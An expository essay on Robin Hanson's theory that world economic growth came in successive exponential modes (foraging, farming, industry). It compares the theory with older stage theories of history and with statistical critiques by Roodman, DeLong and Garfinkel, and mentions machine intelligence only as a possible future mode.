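# Growth modes: foraging, farming, industry and machine intelligence as successive ways of accumulating and applying knowledge

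## Doubling times, world product and the three eras

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate, set by one underlying way of creating and spreading knowledge. The idea comes mainly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who finds three such periods in human history: foraging, farming and industry. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, gives a doubling time for each. The population of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the population of farmers doubled about every 900 years, and industrial output doubles about every 15 years. The farming population therefore grew some 250 times as fast as the foraging population, and industrial output has grown about 60 times as fast as the farming population did.

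### What is growing, and how fast

World product is the total value of everything people produce in a year. Hanson's examples are bananas, submarines and magazine articles. The equivalent for a single country is gross domestic product, or GDP. Statisticians count only the value that each producer adds, so a bakery contributes the price of its bread less the price of the flour it bought. This avoids counting the flour twice. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) values world output in 2025 at about $118 trillion at market exchange rates, or $210 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Comparisons across centuries must also be adjusted for inflation.

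Growth is exponential when the percentage increase stays the same from year to year. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *g* multiplies by e^(*gt*) in *t* years and has doubled when *gt* reaches 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is therefore 0.693 divided by *g*. Dividing 0.693 by one of Hanson's doubling times, in years, gives the yearly growth rate.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over a 70-year life |
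|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.00028% | 0.02% |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.077% | 5.5% |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.6% | about 25-fold |

A forager or a farmer could not have noticed growth of this kind, since one bad harvest would have swamped a lifetime of it.

The 15-year doubling time is short compared with recent growth. According to the IMF, world output grew by an average of 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2017 and by 3.4% in 2025, and Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) gives the Fund's October forecast for 2026 as 3.1%. At that rate output takes almost 23 years to double. Part of the gap comes from Hanson's data, a long series of world product by Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, whose 1998 paper is available as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014). DeLong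 estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by an extra factor of four. Spread evenly over two centuries, that factor adds about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth. Without it, the 4.6% growth rate that gives a 15-year doubling time falls to 3.9%, and the doubling time rises to 18 years.

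There is a good case for some such adjustment, because nobody in 1800 could buy an antibiotic at any price. But its size is a guess, and it makes industrial-era growth look somewhat faster than it does in conventional statistics. With or without the adjustment, growth was much faster in the industrial era than in the farming era, since even doubling every 23 years is about 40 times as fast as doubling every 900.

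### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth the doubling time never changes. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the size of whatever is growing, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes both cases as one equation:

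d*y*/d*t* = *s* · *y*^(1+*B*)

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is *s* at every size and growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, the growth rate rises with size. In the table, *B* = 1 for the hyperbolic case, and both quantities start at 1 and double in the first hundred years.

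| Size | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: yearly rate | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.69% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.69% | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 300 | 0.69% | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 400 | 0.69% | 187.5 | 8% |
| 32 | 500 | 0.69% | 193.75 | 16% |

The hyperbolic doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25, with each taking half as long as the last, so their total never passes 200 years. The quantity becomes infinite in year 200. No real quantity does that, so a hyperbola can describe only part of history.

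The best-known illustration dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. They concluded that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, remarks that this was presumably in jest. That date has now passed, and the world population is about 8 billion. Such a curve requires the growth rate to keep rising as the population grows, but the rate peaked at 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023).

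The paper made a serious point about causes, which Roodman takes up. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, their total also grows at 1% a year, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. Faster-than-exponential growth requires people to affect one another, for instance by copying each other's inventions, so that a larger population gains something that two isolated halves would lack. The shape of the growth curve is therefore a clue to what drives it, but not proof.

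Almost everyone accepts that growth has sped up over the very long run, but people disagree about whether it followed one accelerating curve or sped up in a few steps, with exponential growth within each step. Hanson takes the second view.

### Why population stands in for output

Nobody measured world output before modern times. The long series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* begins in the year 1 and combines World Bank figures from 1990 onwards with two sets of historical growth estimates. For the period before the year 1, and in practice for most of the time before 1800, economists infer output from population.

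They justify this with the theory that Thomas Malthus, the English economist, put forward at the end of the eighteenth century. When farmers adopt a better plough, each family at first eats more, and more of its children survive. But the extra people must work the same land, where each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so income per person falls back towards subsistence. The lasting effect of the plough is a larger population. Economists call a society in this state Malthusian.

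In Kremer's version, output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land. Income per person is *A* divided by *p*^(1−*a*), where 1−*a* is land's share of output. Population grows until income falls back to subsistence. If land's share is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, doubling *A* eventually produces eight times as many people, each no richer than before. Total output is subsistence income times population, so it also rises eightfold. As long as the theory holds, population growth can therefore be used to measure output growth.

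DeLong offers two kinds of evidence that scarcity limited population before industry. European settlers in the Americas, who had ample land and food, roughly doubled their numbers every generation, or about 2.5% growth a year. World population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to 1345, and DeLong infers that scarcity was holding it down. Skeletons also suggest scarcity, since adult men in preindustrial farming societies stood about 63 inches tall, against 69 inches for men before agriculture and for men today.

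DeLong works backwards from there. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew one percentage point faster for each extra $1,165 of world income per person. DeLong applies that relation to the slow population growth of earlier times to infer that incomes were low. He acknowledges that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air". The early part of the world product series is therefore the population series converted into other units. It cannot serve as independent evidence that living standards stood still, because DeLong assumed that at the start.

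After about 1800, population can no longer stand in for world product, because income per person has risen too. World population has grown from about one billion to eight billion since then, though people in many richer countries have chosen to have fewer children since the Second World War. The fastest doubling of population on record, from 2.5 to 5 billion, took 37 years, from 1950 to 1987. Hanson's three doubling times therefore compare people in the first two eras with goods and services in the third. The comparison is fair if the Malthusian account of the first two eras is right, but unreliable otherwise.

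### How firm the early numbers are

The population figures vary widely in quality. Kremer's source for the period after 200 BC draws mainly on historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. The evidence for earlier periods is archaeological and anthropological, and it is very thin before 10,000 BC.

The estimated growth rate for foraging depends chiefly on two population estimates. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, starts with about 10,000 people two million years ago, a figure geneticists derived from the variation among living humans, and ends with about 4 million at the beginning of farming. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Hanson's only estimate in between, half a million people around 750,000 BC, is close to what steady growth at that rate would give. The geneticists said only that they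 could not reject exponential growth, which is much weaker than finding it.

The forager population may also not have grown steadily. According to Our World in Data, the world held well under one million people for much of the time between the appearance of modern *Homo sapiens* and 10,000 BCE, and the species often came close to extinction. If there were already half a million people 750,000 years ago, the population must have grown little or shrunk for long stretches.

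The estimate of the average doubling time is more reliable than the claim that growth was steady. The doubling time would be about 375,000 years if the true starting population was 100,000, ten times Hanson's figure, and about 170,000 years if it was 1,000. A tenfold error in the starting population therefore changes the doubling time by less than a factor of two, and growth under foraging remains more than a hundred times slower than under farming.

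The doubling time for the farming era depends on the start date. Kremer lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and 170 million in the year 1. At the growth rate of the first 5,000 years, world population would have taken about 15,000 years to double, but over the next 5,000 years the average doubling time fell to just under 1,000 years. Our World in Data calculates average growth of 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700, or a doubling time of about 1,700 years. Hanson's figure of 900 years applies to the farming population, and to the world as a whole only after farmers had become the majority.

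The population figure for 5000 BC is also uncertain. DeLong mentions one estimate about eight times as high as the others, which would mean that population doubled only about every 2,400 years between then and the year 1. The other estimates agree closely, but DeLong warns that this does not make them correct. Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference in growth between farming and foraging. It is much harder to establish from such data whether growth was constant within either era.

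### Knowledge as an input that use does not exhaust

If the rates are even roughly right, something must explain why they differ so much, and the usual candidate is knowledge. Most inputs to production serve one user at a time. An ox ploughing one field cannot plough another, and seed can be sown only once. But many people can use the same idea at once. A second farm needs its own ox and plough, but nobody has to invent the plough again. Economists call such a good non-rival, and Kremer, following Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer, infers that the cost of inventing a technology does not depend on how many people will use it.

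In standard growth models, doubling land, labour and equipment doubles output if knowledge stays the same, and more than doubles it if knowledge also improves. Roodman points out that growth theorists can therefore explain acceleration quite easily, but have more trouble explaining why growth in the leading economies has been so steady for two hundred years.

Although knowledge is non-rival, people still have to create it, store it in memory, writing or the design of tools, and copy it, and they need the skill and means to apply it. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich without having invented very much because its people have the education and institutions to use what others invented. Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) had more people and access to much the same ideas, but was poor.

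Innovation is finding a better way of doing something, and diffusion is the spread of that way to other people. The classic study of diffusion is of hybrid maize in Iowa. According to Weltagrarbericht, the website of an international assessment of agriculture, uptake starts slowly, then expands rapidly, and tapers off when every farmer who can use the innovation has adopted it. A graph of the share of adopters over time is S-shaped. Breeding the maize was the innovation, but most of the gain in output came as more farms planted it.

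In practice, creating innovations and spreading them are linked. Hanson observes that most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing rather than from research laboratories, so a device that spreads widely also tends to improve faster. The distinction still matters to the argument. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes the great accelerations of the past more to better ways of diffusing innovations than to better ways of creating them, though he is least sure about the industrial one.

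The thesis is that foragers, farmers and industrial societies each created, stored, copied and applied knowledge in their own way, and that these differences determined how fast their economies grew. Machine intelligence may bring another way, with an economic doubling time far shorter than 15 years.

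## Earlier theories that divided history into stages

The idea of the three eras is much older than the growth rates Hanson attaches to them. Aristotle sorted societies into hunters, herders and farmers. In the mid-eighteenth century, several writers turned such lists into histories in which one way of living leads to the next. Scholars have disagreed ever since about what marks a stage and what ends it.

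### Hunting, herding, farming and commerce

On Christmas Eve 1762 Adam Smith told students at Glasgow that mankind passes through four ages: those of hunters, shepherds, agriculture and commerce. The students' notes, available as the Online Library of Liberty's *Lectures On Jurisprudence* (2017), include a thought experiment in which ten or twelve people settle on an uninhabited island and live by hunting and fishing. As their numbers grow, game becomes too uncertain a living, so they tame animals, which Smith thought took less skill than growing plants. When the herds can no longer feed everyone, they till the land. The age of commerce follows as the trades separate and people exchange what they do not need, at first among themselves and then with other nations.

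Smith was writing about law, and the ages mattered to him because each needed different rules of property. Tartar herders punished theft with death, whereas the hunters of North America, who owned almost nothing, gave it little attention. Growth rates were not part of his argument. According to Menudo, in *Turgot, Smith and Steuart on Stadial Histories*, writers of such histories wanted to explain the rise of commerce and manufacturing in Europe over the previous three centuries, and had no notion of growing production.

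In France, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a future finance minister, had sketched a similar history in 1750. In *Notes on Universal History*, Turgot writes that hunters need so much land that they scatter into tiny nations. Herding begins wherever there are animals that people can tame, and herders in fertile country become farmers. Farmland feeds more people than it takes to work it, and the rest build towns, trade and practise crafts. Turgot therefore treats commerce as a product of the farm surplus, not as a separate stage. He also argues that knowledge accumulates because humans can fix their ideas in signs and hand them on as a heritage "continually augmented". Even conquest helps, in his view, by mixing peoples who would otherwise have learned nothing from one another.

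According to DeLong, the historian Ronald Meek believed that Smith, Turgot and others reached the four stages independently. Montesquieu had argued in 1748 that a people's laws depend on how it gets its living, and Meek saw the four stages as the natural next step. Menudo also finds no proven influence between Smith and Turgot, and notes that they disagreed about what farming societies need to become commercial, with Turgot requiring accumulated capital and Smith a market. Because both built on Montesquieu, their agreement on the rest is weaker evidence for the sequence than it appears.

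Smith's examples do not fit his four-stage sequence well. Paganelli (2022), in *Adam Smith and Economic Development in Theory and Practice*, points out that the Tartars and Arabs he describes had been shepherds for as long as anyone could tell, and that his North Americans grew some maize without ever having kept herds. In *The Wealth of Nations* Smith calls the development of Europe "unnatural and retrograde", because foreign trade and manufacturing came before better farming. Paganelli concludes that the stages classify kinds of society and do not describe a path between them, and that if Smith used them as a path at all, it was to discredit that idea. This last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the lectures, where Smith says plainly that mankind passes through the four stages. But the examples show that he knew of no society that had gone through all of them in order.

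### Property and invention

Karl Marx divided history by ownership. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he argued that people enter into "relations of production", in legal terms property relations, that suit the productive forces of their time. The forces develop until these relations hold them back, and then "an era of social revolution" begins. Marx lists four modes of production: Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois. Societies in the first three lived mainly by farming, so most of his dividing lines fall inside what Hanson treats as a single era. On Hanson's reading, the difference between slavery and serfdom, though great for labourers, had little effect on how fast the world economy grew.

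The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan used inventions instead. Morgan, in *Ancient Society* (1877), distinguishes seven stages, which the table groups into four periods.

| Period | What opens its stages | Length, on Morgan's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Savagery | The first humans; then fishing and fire; then the bow and arrow | 60,000 years |
| Older barbarism | Pottery | 20,000 years |
| Middle and later barbarism | Domestic animals, or irrigation and adobe building in the Americas; then iron smelting | 15,000 years |
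| Civilization | A phonetic alphabet and written literature | 5,000 years |

Morgan would have preferred to divide history by ways of getting food, but thought research had not gone far enough to do so. He called the boundary at pottery "necessarily arbitrary". Because most Polynesians had neither pots nor bows, his scheme ranked them with the foragers of Australia, although they grew crops and crossed the Pacific by canoe. Morgan also ranked races, and attributed "inferior mental endowments" to the peoples of the Americas. But he observed that they had no contact with the inventors of the eastern hemisphere, which would explain their lack of iron without any difference in mental ability.

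The period lengths in the table reflect an early version of the claim that history speeds up. Morgan held that progress had been "essentially geometrical", because each piece of knowledge helps people gain the next. He assumed that humans had existed for 100,000 years and divided the total so that the periods grew shorter, so the figures illustrate his belief in acceleration but are not evidence for it. He also thought that even the most advanced peoples stopped progressing at certain points until a great invention, such as iron smelting, allowed them to advance again, which is closer to a series of steps than to a smooth curve.

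Friedrich Engels wrote that Morgan had "discovered afresh" the materialist theory of history. In *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884), he combined that theory with Morgan's account, arguing that rising productivity brings private property, exchange and differences of wealth, which eventually break up a society founded on kinship. In his account, productivity still matters only for its effect on how people live together.

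### Revolutions that show in the population figures

The twentieth-century archaeologist V. Gordon Childe came closer to using growth to separate the stages. In *The Urban Revolution* (1950), he used "revolution" to mean a change in economy and society that came with a large rise in population, one that would appear as a bend in the population graph if the figures existed. Childe made "Neolithic Revolution" the usual name for the beginning of farming. According to the history website Age of Revolutions (2020), he believed that economic innovations such as domestication, irrigation and metalworking had transformed prehistoric societies much as the Industrial Revolution transformed modern ones. The table of contents of his *Man makes himself* (1963), a reprint of a 1936 book, also lists an Urban Revolution and a "revolution in human knowledge".

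Childe's test does not clearly favour farming over cities. In Kremer's series, world population grew very little in the first five thousand years of farming. It then rose from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, when the first cities appeared in Mesopotamia, and to 27 million by 2000 BC. Farmers may at last have become numerous enough to affect the world total, but the figures are too rough to rule out a contribution from cities, writing and irrigation.

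In *The Economic History of World Population* (1962), the Italian economic historian Carlo Cipolla recognised only two breaks in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He distinguished the stages by how people obtained energy. Farmers controlled the plants and animals that convert sunlight into food and muscle power, and industry added engines that run on coal and oil. Cipolla used the same three eras as Hanson but did not assign each a fixed growth rate.

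Two years earlier, the ecologist Edward Deevey had drawn the population graph that Childe lacked. His *Scientific American* article *The Human Population* showed three surges, which followed the making of tools, the adoption of farming and the rise of science and industry. The curve levelled off after the first two surges, as if each revolution had raised the limit on how many people the earth could feed and growth had stopped at the new limit.

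Hanson suspects that many who drew such graphs were looking at ordinary exponential growth without realising it. They used logarithmic scales for both population and time, so the period from a million to 100,000 years ago took up as much space as the period from 100,000 to 10,000 years ago. A population that doubles every 230,000 years grows about fifteenfold in the first period and by less than a third in the second, so its curve rises steeply and then flattens even though its growth rate is constant. The choice of axes may therefore partly explain Deevey's plateaus. His prehistoric figures were also weak. Hanson calls them speculations from a single source and replaced them with the geneticists' estimates.

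According to Hanson, Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer speculated in 1994 that a fourth surge, after Deevey's three, was beginning. They thought this "information" pulse might raise population by another order of magnitude, but, by Hanson's account, they did not develop the idea.

### Eras defined by knowledge

Simon Kuznets, who did much to create modern national accounts, defined economic eras by their source of growth. His Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth* (Kuznets 1971), uses the term "epochal innovations" for advances in knowledge that drive growth for a long period and spread to a large part of the world. An economic epoch is the period that such an advance dominates, together with the kind of growth it produces. Kuznets dates the modern epoch from the late eighteenth century and identifies its main advance as the use of science as the basis of technology. This process reinforces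 itself, since the mass use of inventions pays for more research and provides better instruments and new data.

Kuznets's scheme is the closest of the earlier ones to growth modes, and he was careful about its limits. He argued that new technology yields little until institutions and beliefs adjust to it. Steam power and large factories, for example, did not suit family firms, illiteracy or slavery. The modern epoch had reached countries with barely a quarter of the world's people. He also called the division into epochs "a complicated intellectual choice", and wondered whether the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s reflected a greater potential in technology or only a recovery from depression and war. Growth in the rich countries slowed soon afterwards, so those two decades would have been a poor reason to announce a new epoch.

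In *Plough, Sword and Book* (1988), the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner described foraging, agrarian and industrial societies by how they produce and how they think. The objects in the title stand for production, coercion and cognition. Among foragers, ideas about nature are bound up with ritual and social duty. In agrarian societies, a literate clergy guards a fixed doctrine and armed rulers take the surplus, so people usually gain more by seizing wealth than by producing it. In industrial society, people treat facts as separate from authority and expect knowledge to keep growing. Gellner denied that any law moves societies from one stage to the next, and he regarded the escape from agrarian life as an unlikely accident. If he was right, reaching a certain size or level of technology does not guarantee a new way of growing.

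David Christian, the historian who popularised "Big History", explains history through collective learning, an account that centres on knowledge and relies much less on stages. *Collective Learning as a Key Concept in Big History*, by Baker, defines collective learning as the ability to accumulate more innovation in each generation than the next one loses. Better techniques allow the land to support more people, a larger population includes more potential innovators, and their innovations allow the land to support still more people. This cycle occurs in foraging, farming and industry.

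This loop alone predicts gradual, hyperbolic acceleration. It doesn't explain why growth would stay at one rate for thousands of years and then jump to another. A supporter of growth modes must add something that speeds up the loop itself, such as a change in how people store ideas or pass them on.

Baker's population figures add to the doubts about a steady foraging rate. He believes that the eruption of Mount Toba, about 74,000 years ago, left perhaps 10,000 people alive, though other researchers dispute that there was such a catastrophe. He estimates that there were half a million people 30,000 years ago and six million when farming began. On those figures, the population would have doubled about every 8,000 years until 30,000 years ago and every 5,000 or 6,000 years after that, far faster than Hanson's average for the whole era. Part of this growth would be recovery from the disaster,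 and recovery requires no new knowledge.

### What the growth-modes view changes

Hanson keeps the idea of a few long eras with rare breaks between them. He uses the same three eras as Cipolla and Gellner, as does the writer Jason Crawford, but he adds a new test for when an era begins. The growth rate of the whole world economy must rise to a new level and stay there. A change in diet, property or government begins an era only if it has that effect.

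Herding therefore doesn't count as a separate stage. Hanson's "farming" covers animals as well as plants, and Baker dates the first herds and the first crops in south-west Asia only about a thousand years apart, roughly the time the farming population took to double. The two would be hard to tell apart in world population figures. For the same reason, Marx's ancient and feudal modes don't count as separate stages either.

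It is less clear whether commerce was a separate growth mode. Merchants traded over long distances for thousands of years while world population doubled only about once a millennium, which suggests that trade alone did not produce a new growth rate. But one of Hanson's fits to the data needed an extra term, dominant from about 1730 and doubling every 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. Smith was describing commercial society at around that time. The term may only reflect a slow start to industry, as Hanson thinks, but the figures do not rule out a commercial phase between farming and factories.

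### The objection that no sequence existed

The political scientist James C. Scott, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the sequence. In *Against the Grain* (2017), Scott argues that people in Mesopotamia lived in villages and raised crops for some four thousand years before the first lasting states, while they continued to hunt, fish, gather and herd, changing the mix as conditions changed. Graeber and Wengrow's *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) describes peoples who took up farming and later dropped it. The builders of Stonehenge had given up cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their pigs and cattle. In these writers' view, scholars impose the labels "forager" and "farmer" on people who moved freely between foraging and farming.

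Foragers could also live in ways that stage theories reserve for farmers. The archaeologist Ian Morris describes the graves at Sungir, north-east of Moscow, from around 32,000 BC, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*. People there buried their dead, including children, in clothes sewn with thousands of hand-drilled beads, beside mammoth tusks that had taken hundreds of hours to straighten. If the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would assume they held the family of a powerful chief. Morris says the most popular explanation is that a few people gained control of an unusually rich spot but could not build anything larger without farming. Others conclude that complex societies never depended on farming and that people were always free to choose or refuse them.

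Defenders of growth modes can reply that their claim concerns the world total and does not require any particular society to pass through the stages. Sungir and Stonehenge refute a law that every people must follow, but they hardly alter a world average. A long period of mixture is also to be expected. If farmers begin as 1% of the population and double every 900 years while the number of foragers barely changes, they need about 6,000 years to equal the foragers in number. In Hanson's account, the two economies likewise coexisted for several millennia before farming became the larger, around 5000 BC.

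The reply works well against examples of single societies that skipped a stage or went backwards. It works less well against Scott's point that the same families foraged and farmed, because the arithmetic depends on two separate populations, each with its own growth rate. One could measure the share of food that came from crops and herds instead of counting farmers, but nobody has such figures for the whole world in 8000 BC. It is also somewhat unclear what a world average means for so early a date. Morris describes tens of thousands of local experiments that only gradually merged into a global one. A total for peoples who had no contact need not reflect any shared way of spreading knowledge.

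A world average also cannot identify the cause of a break. Scott suggests that settled women had children closer together than women who had to carry infants from camp to camp, so farmers could outnumber foragers even though they were less healthy. That would raise the growth rate even if no one had found a better way to learn. This explains well how farmers filled the best land, but it explains less well why their numbers kept doubling for thousands of years, since under Malthusian conditions extra births soon run into the limits of the food supply. Continued growth needed new land, better crops or more irrigation, and the last two depended on knowledge that farmers had to discover and pass on.

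## The claim that growth came in separate exponential modes

Hanson got his doubling times by fitting curves to a single series of 54 numbers from two million BC to the year 2000. The series measures world product by the number of people it could have supported at subsistence. Most of the points are DeLong's, but Hanson replaced the three oldest population figures, which were Deevey's, with two newer ones. He looked for the set of exponential curves that came closest to the points, measuring the gaps in logarithms so that a 10% miss counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950.

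### The two fits

The simplest way to combine exponential curves is to add them. World product is then the sum of several economies, each growing at its own fixed rate. The slowest starts far ahead, and the faster ones overtake it in turn. Hanson used four exponential terms because three, one for each era, fitted visibly much worse. He preferred another version, which has three terms and joins them with a formula that allows each transition to be abrupt or gradual.

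| Mode | Four-term sum: doubling time | Largest term from | Three-term version: doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | | 1.7% | |

These figures come from the revision of 3 May 2000, and other versions differ. When Hanson announced the work in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he already described a sequence of exponential modes. The current one had lasted about a century and doubled every 15 years, and a possible next one would double in anything from a month to four years. He issued a substantially newer version in October 2000. His wording about the future also became more cautious. In May 2000 he found it hard to avoid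 concluding that the world would "likely" see another great speed-up within a century, but in the abstract of a later version he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

The best hyperbola had an average error of 10%, and it would have become infinite in 2004. The comparison favors separate modes, but it was uneven because each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola of this kind has at most three. A curve with more adjustable numbers can follow almost any series more closely. The gap between 1.8% and 1.7% is also tiny compared with the uncertainty in the data. Roodman weights his observations by published margins of error for world population, which are 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC.

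As a harder test, Hanson also refitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and used them to project the twentieth century. The four-term sum gave a 35-fold rise in world product by 2000, very close to the 37-fold rise in the series. This is impressive because the 15-year term had not yet become the largest by 1900. But Hanson had chosen the number of terms after seeing the whole series, and about a factor of two of the 37-fold rise comes from DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, if that allowance is spread evenly over two centuries. The three-term version gave only a 22-fold rise. It found nearly the same industrial doubling time as before, 6.4 years, but put the takeover around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

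### The 58-year term and the transition of 2020

In the four-term sum, the term that doubles every 58 years is the largest from 1730 to 1903, a period that includes the steam engine, the railway and the telegraph. If it is a real mode, there have been four modes and the Industrial Revolution belongs mostly to the third. If it only improves the fit, as Hanson believes, the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to describe. That might be because countries industrialised at different times, so the world total would have sped up slowly even if each country had changed quickly.

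The three-term version removes the patch but gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of 11% a year, a rate the world economy has never come near. Hanson argues that the world is only in the middle of a long transition, so growth is still far below its final rate. The fitted numbers imply the following path.

| Year | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 1.1% |
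| 1900 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 5.0% |
| 2026 | 5.7% |

Growth since 2000 has not followed this path. The IMF's figure for 2025 is 3.4%, and adding 0.7 points to match DeLong's treatment of new goods brings it only to about 4%. The four-term sum, in which growth levels off at 4.6%, has come closer, although Hanson liked it less. He also saw that a takeover in 2020 is odd in itself, since much of the modern non-farming economy, including car factories, would have to count as part of the old "farming" mode.

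The growth rate within a mode is supposed to be roughly constant, but in Hanson's preferred version it has been climbing for three centuries and would not complete 90% of its rise until about 2230. So over the only centuries with reasonably good data, this version looks much like continuous acceleration.

The farming transition is much sharper in the same fit, taking about 2,400 years to go from one-tenth to nine-tenths complete. But Hanson later wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* that his model predicts smooth acceleration from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full-speed farming about 5,000 years ago. He found support in archaeology, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden creative revolution 50,000 years ago, an extra break that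 Hanson's scheme lacks. But they are at least as consistent with a single accelerating curve as with separate modes.

### What the data assume

DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, on Malthusian assumptions, so any bend in the population curve also appears in the output curve. The output curve is therefore not independent evidence of a break, and it misses any rise in income that came without faster population growth.

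Roodman compared DeLong's inferred incomes with estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison published later. Maddison estimated that world income per person fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method gives a large rise in the first period, from $404 to $494, and a small one in the second, to $512. Roodman also doubts the principle behind the method, because DeLong took the link between income and population growth from a time when the world was leaving Malthusian conditions and applied it to earlier ages.

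Roodman's own series has a similar weakness. He uses Maddison's figures where they exist, assumes an income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC, and lets income move with population in between. As a result, income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

These assumptions matter most around 1800, when the industrial mode is supposed to emerge and the series begins to change from a count of people into a measure of production. DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods also begins in 1800. Roodman leaves it out because goods also improved in quality and variety between 800 and 1800, and nobody has measured by how much. The allowance makes the jump in growth at 1800 larger, though there would still be a jump without it.

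The forager mode has the weakest support. Hanson's estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC came from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, who assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres. Roodman multiplied these numbers and got 9.65 million, nearly twenty times the published figure and more than twice the usual estimate for the beginning of farming. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The geneticists' figure of 10,000 people two million years ago refers only to the breeding population from which people now living descend, so more people may have been alive. If Weiss's estimate is discarded, the forager mode rests on only the first and last population estimates, and an exponential curve can pass through any two points.

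### One accelerating curve with random shocks

The main alternative to separate modes is that growth has sped up continuously as the economy has grown. Earlier hyperbolic models of this idea were too rigid because they left no room for chance events. Roodman keeps their central feature, a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy, and adds a decay term and continuous random shocks. These shocks have lasting effects. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, which slows growth and delays later inventions.

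Roodman prefers to fit this model to data from 10,000 BC onwards, which gives a strength for the size effect, *B*, of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Setting decay and luck aside, an economy ten times as large would grow about three and a half times as fast. In Open Philanthropy's plain-language account, Roodman shows twenty simulated histories that start from the same point in 10,000 BC. One takes off by 3000 BC, while others have not by AD 5000. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of simulations.

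The model does worse with the Industrial Revolution. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for later dates, adding the new data each time. Output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, but since 1990 it has been low four times in a row. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without such runs. A sudden jump to a new and fairly steady growth rate would produce this pattern, so Roodman's check gives separate modes some support, at least for industry.

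Roodman's series is less informative about the earlier break, because it begins in 10,000 BC and leaves out almost all of the foraging era. He also fitted the model to data going back a million years. Starting from the economy of that time, the model gave a 98% chance that growth would never take off. He suggests that the appearance of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago may have changed how technology develops, so that no single set of numbers fits both periods. If so, there was at least one break, though not at the date Hanson gives for farming.

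### Whether the early data can decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeologists have estimated populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and Garfinkel thought these better-grounded figures were, if anything, weak evidence against steady acceleration. A simple regression on world population up to 1700 puts *B* between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean a constant growth rate, and its upper end is just below Roodman's estimate.

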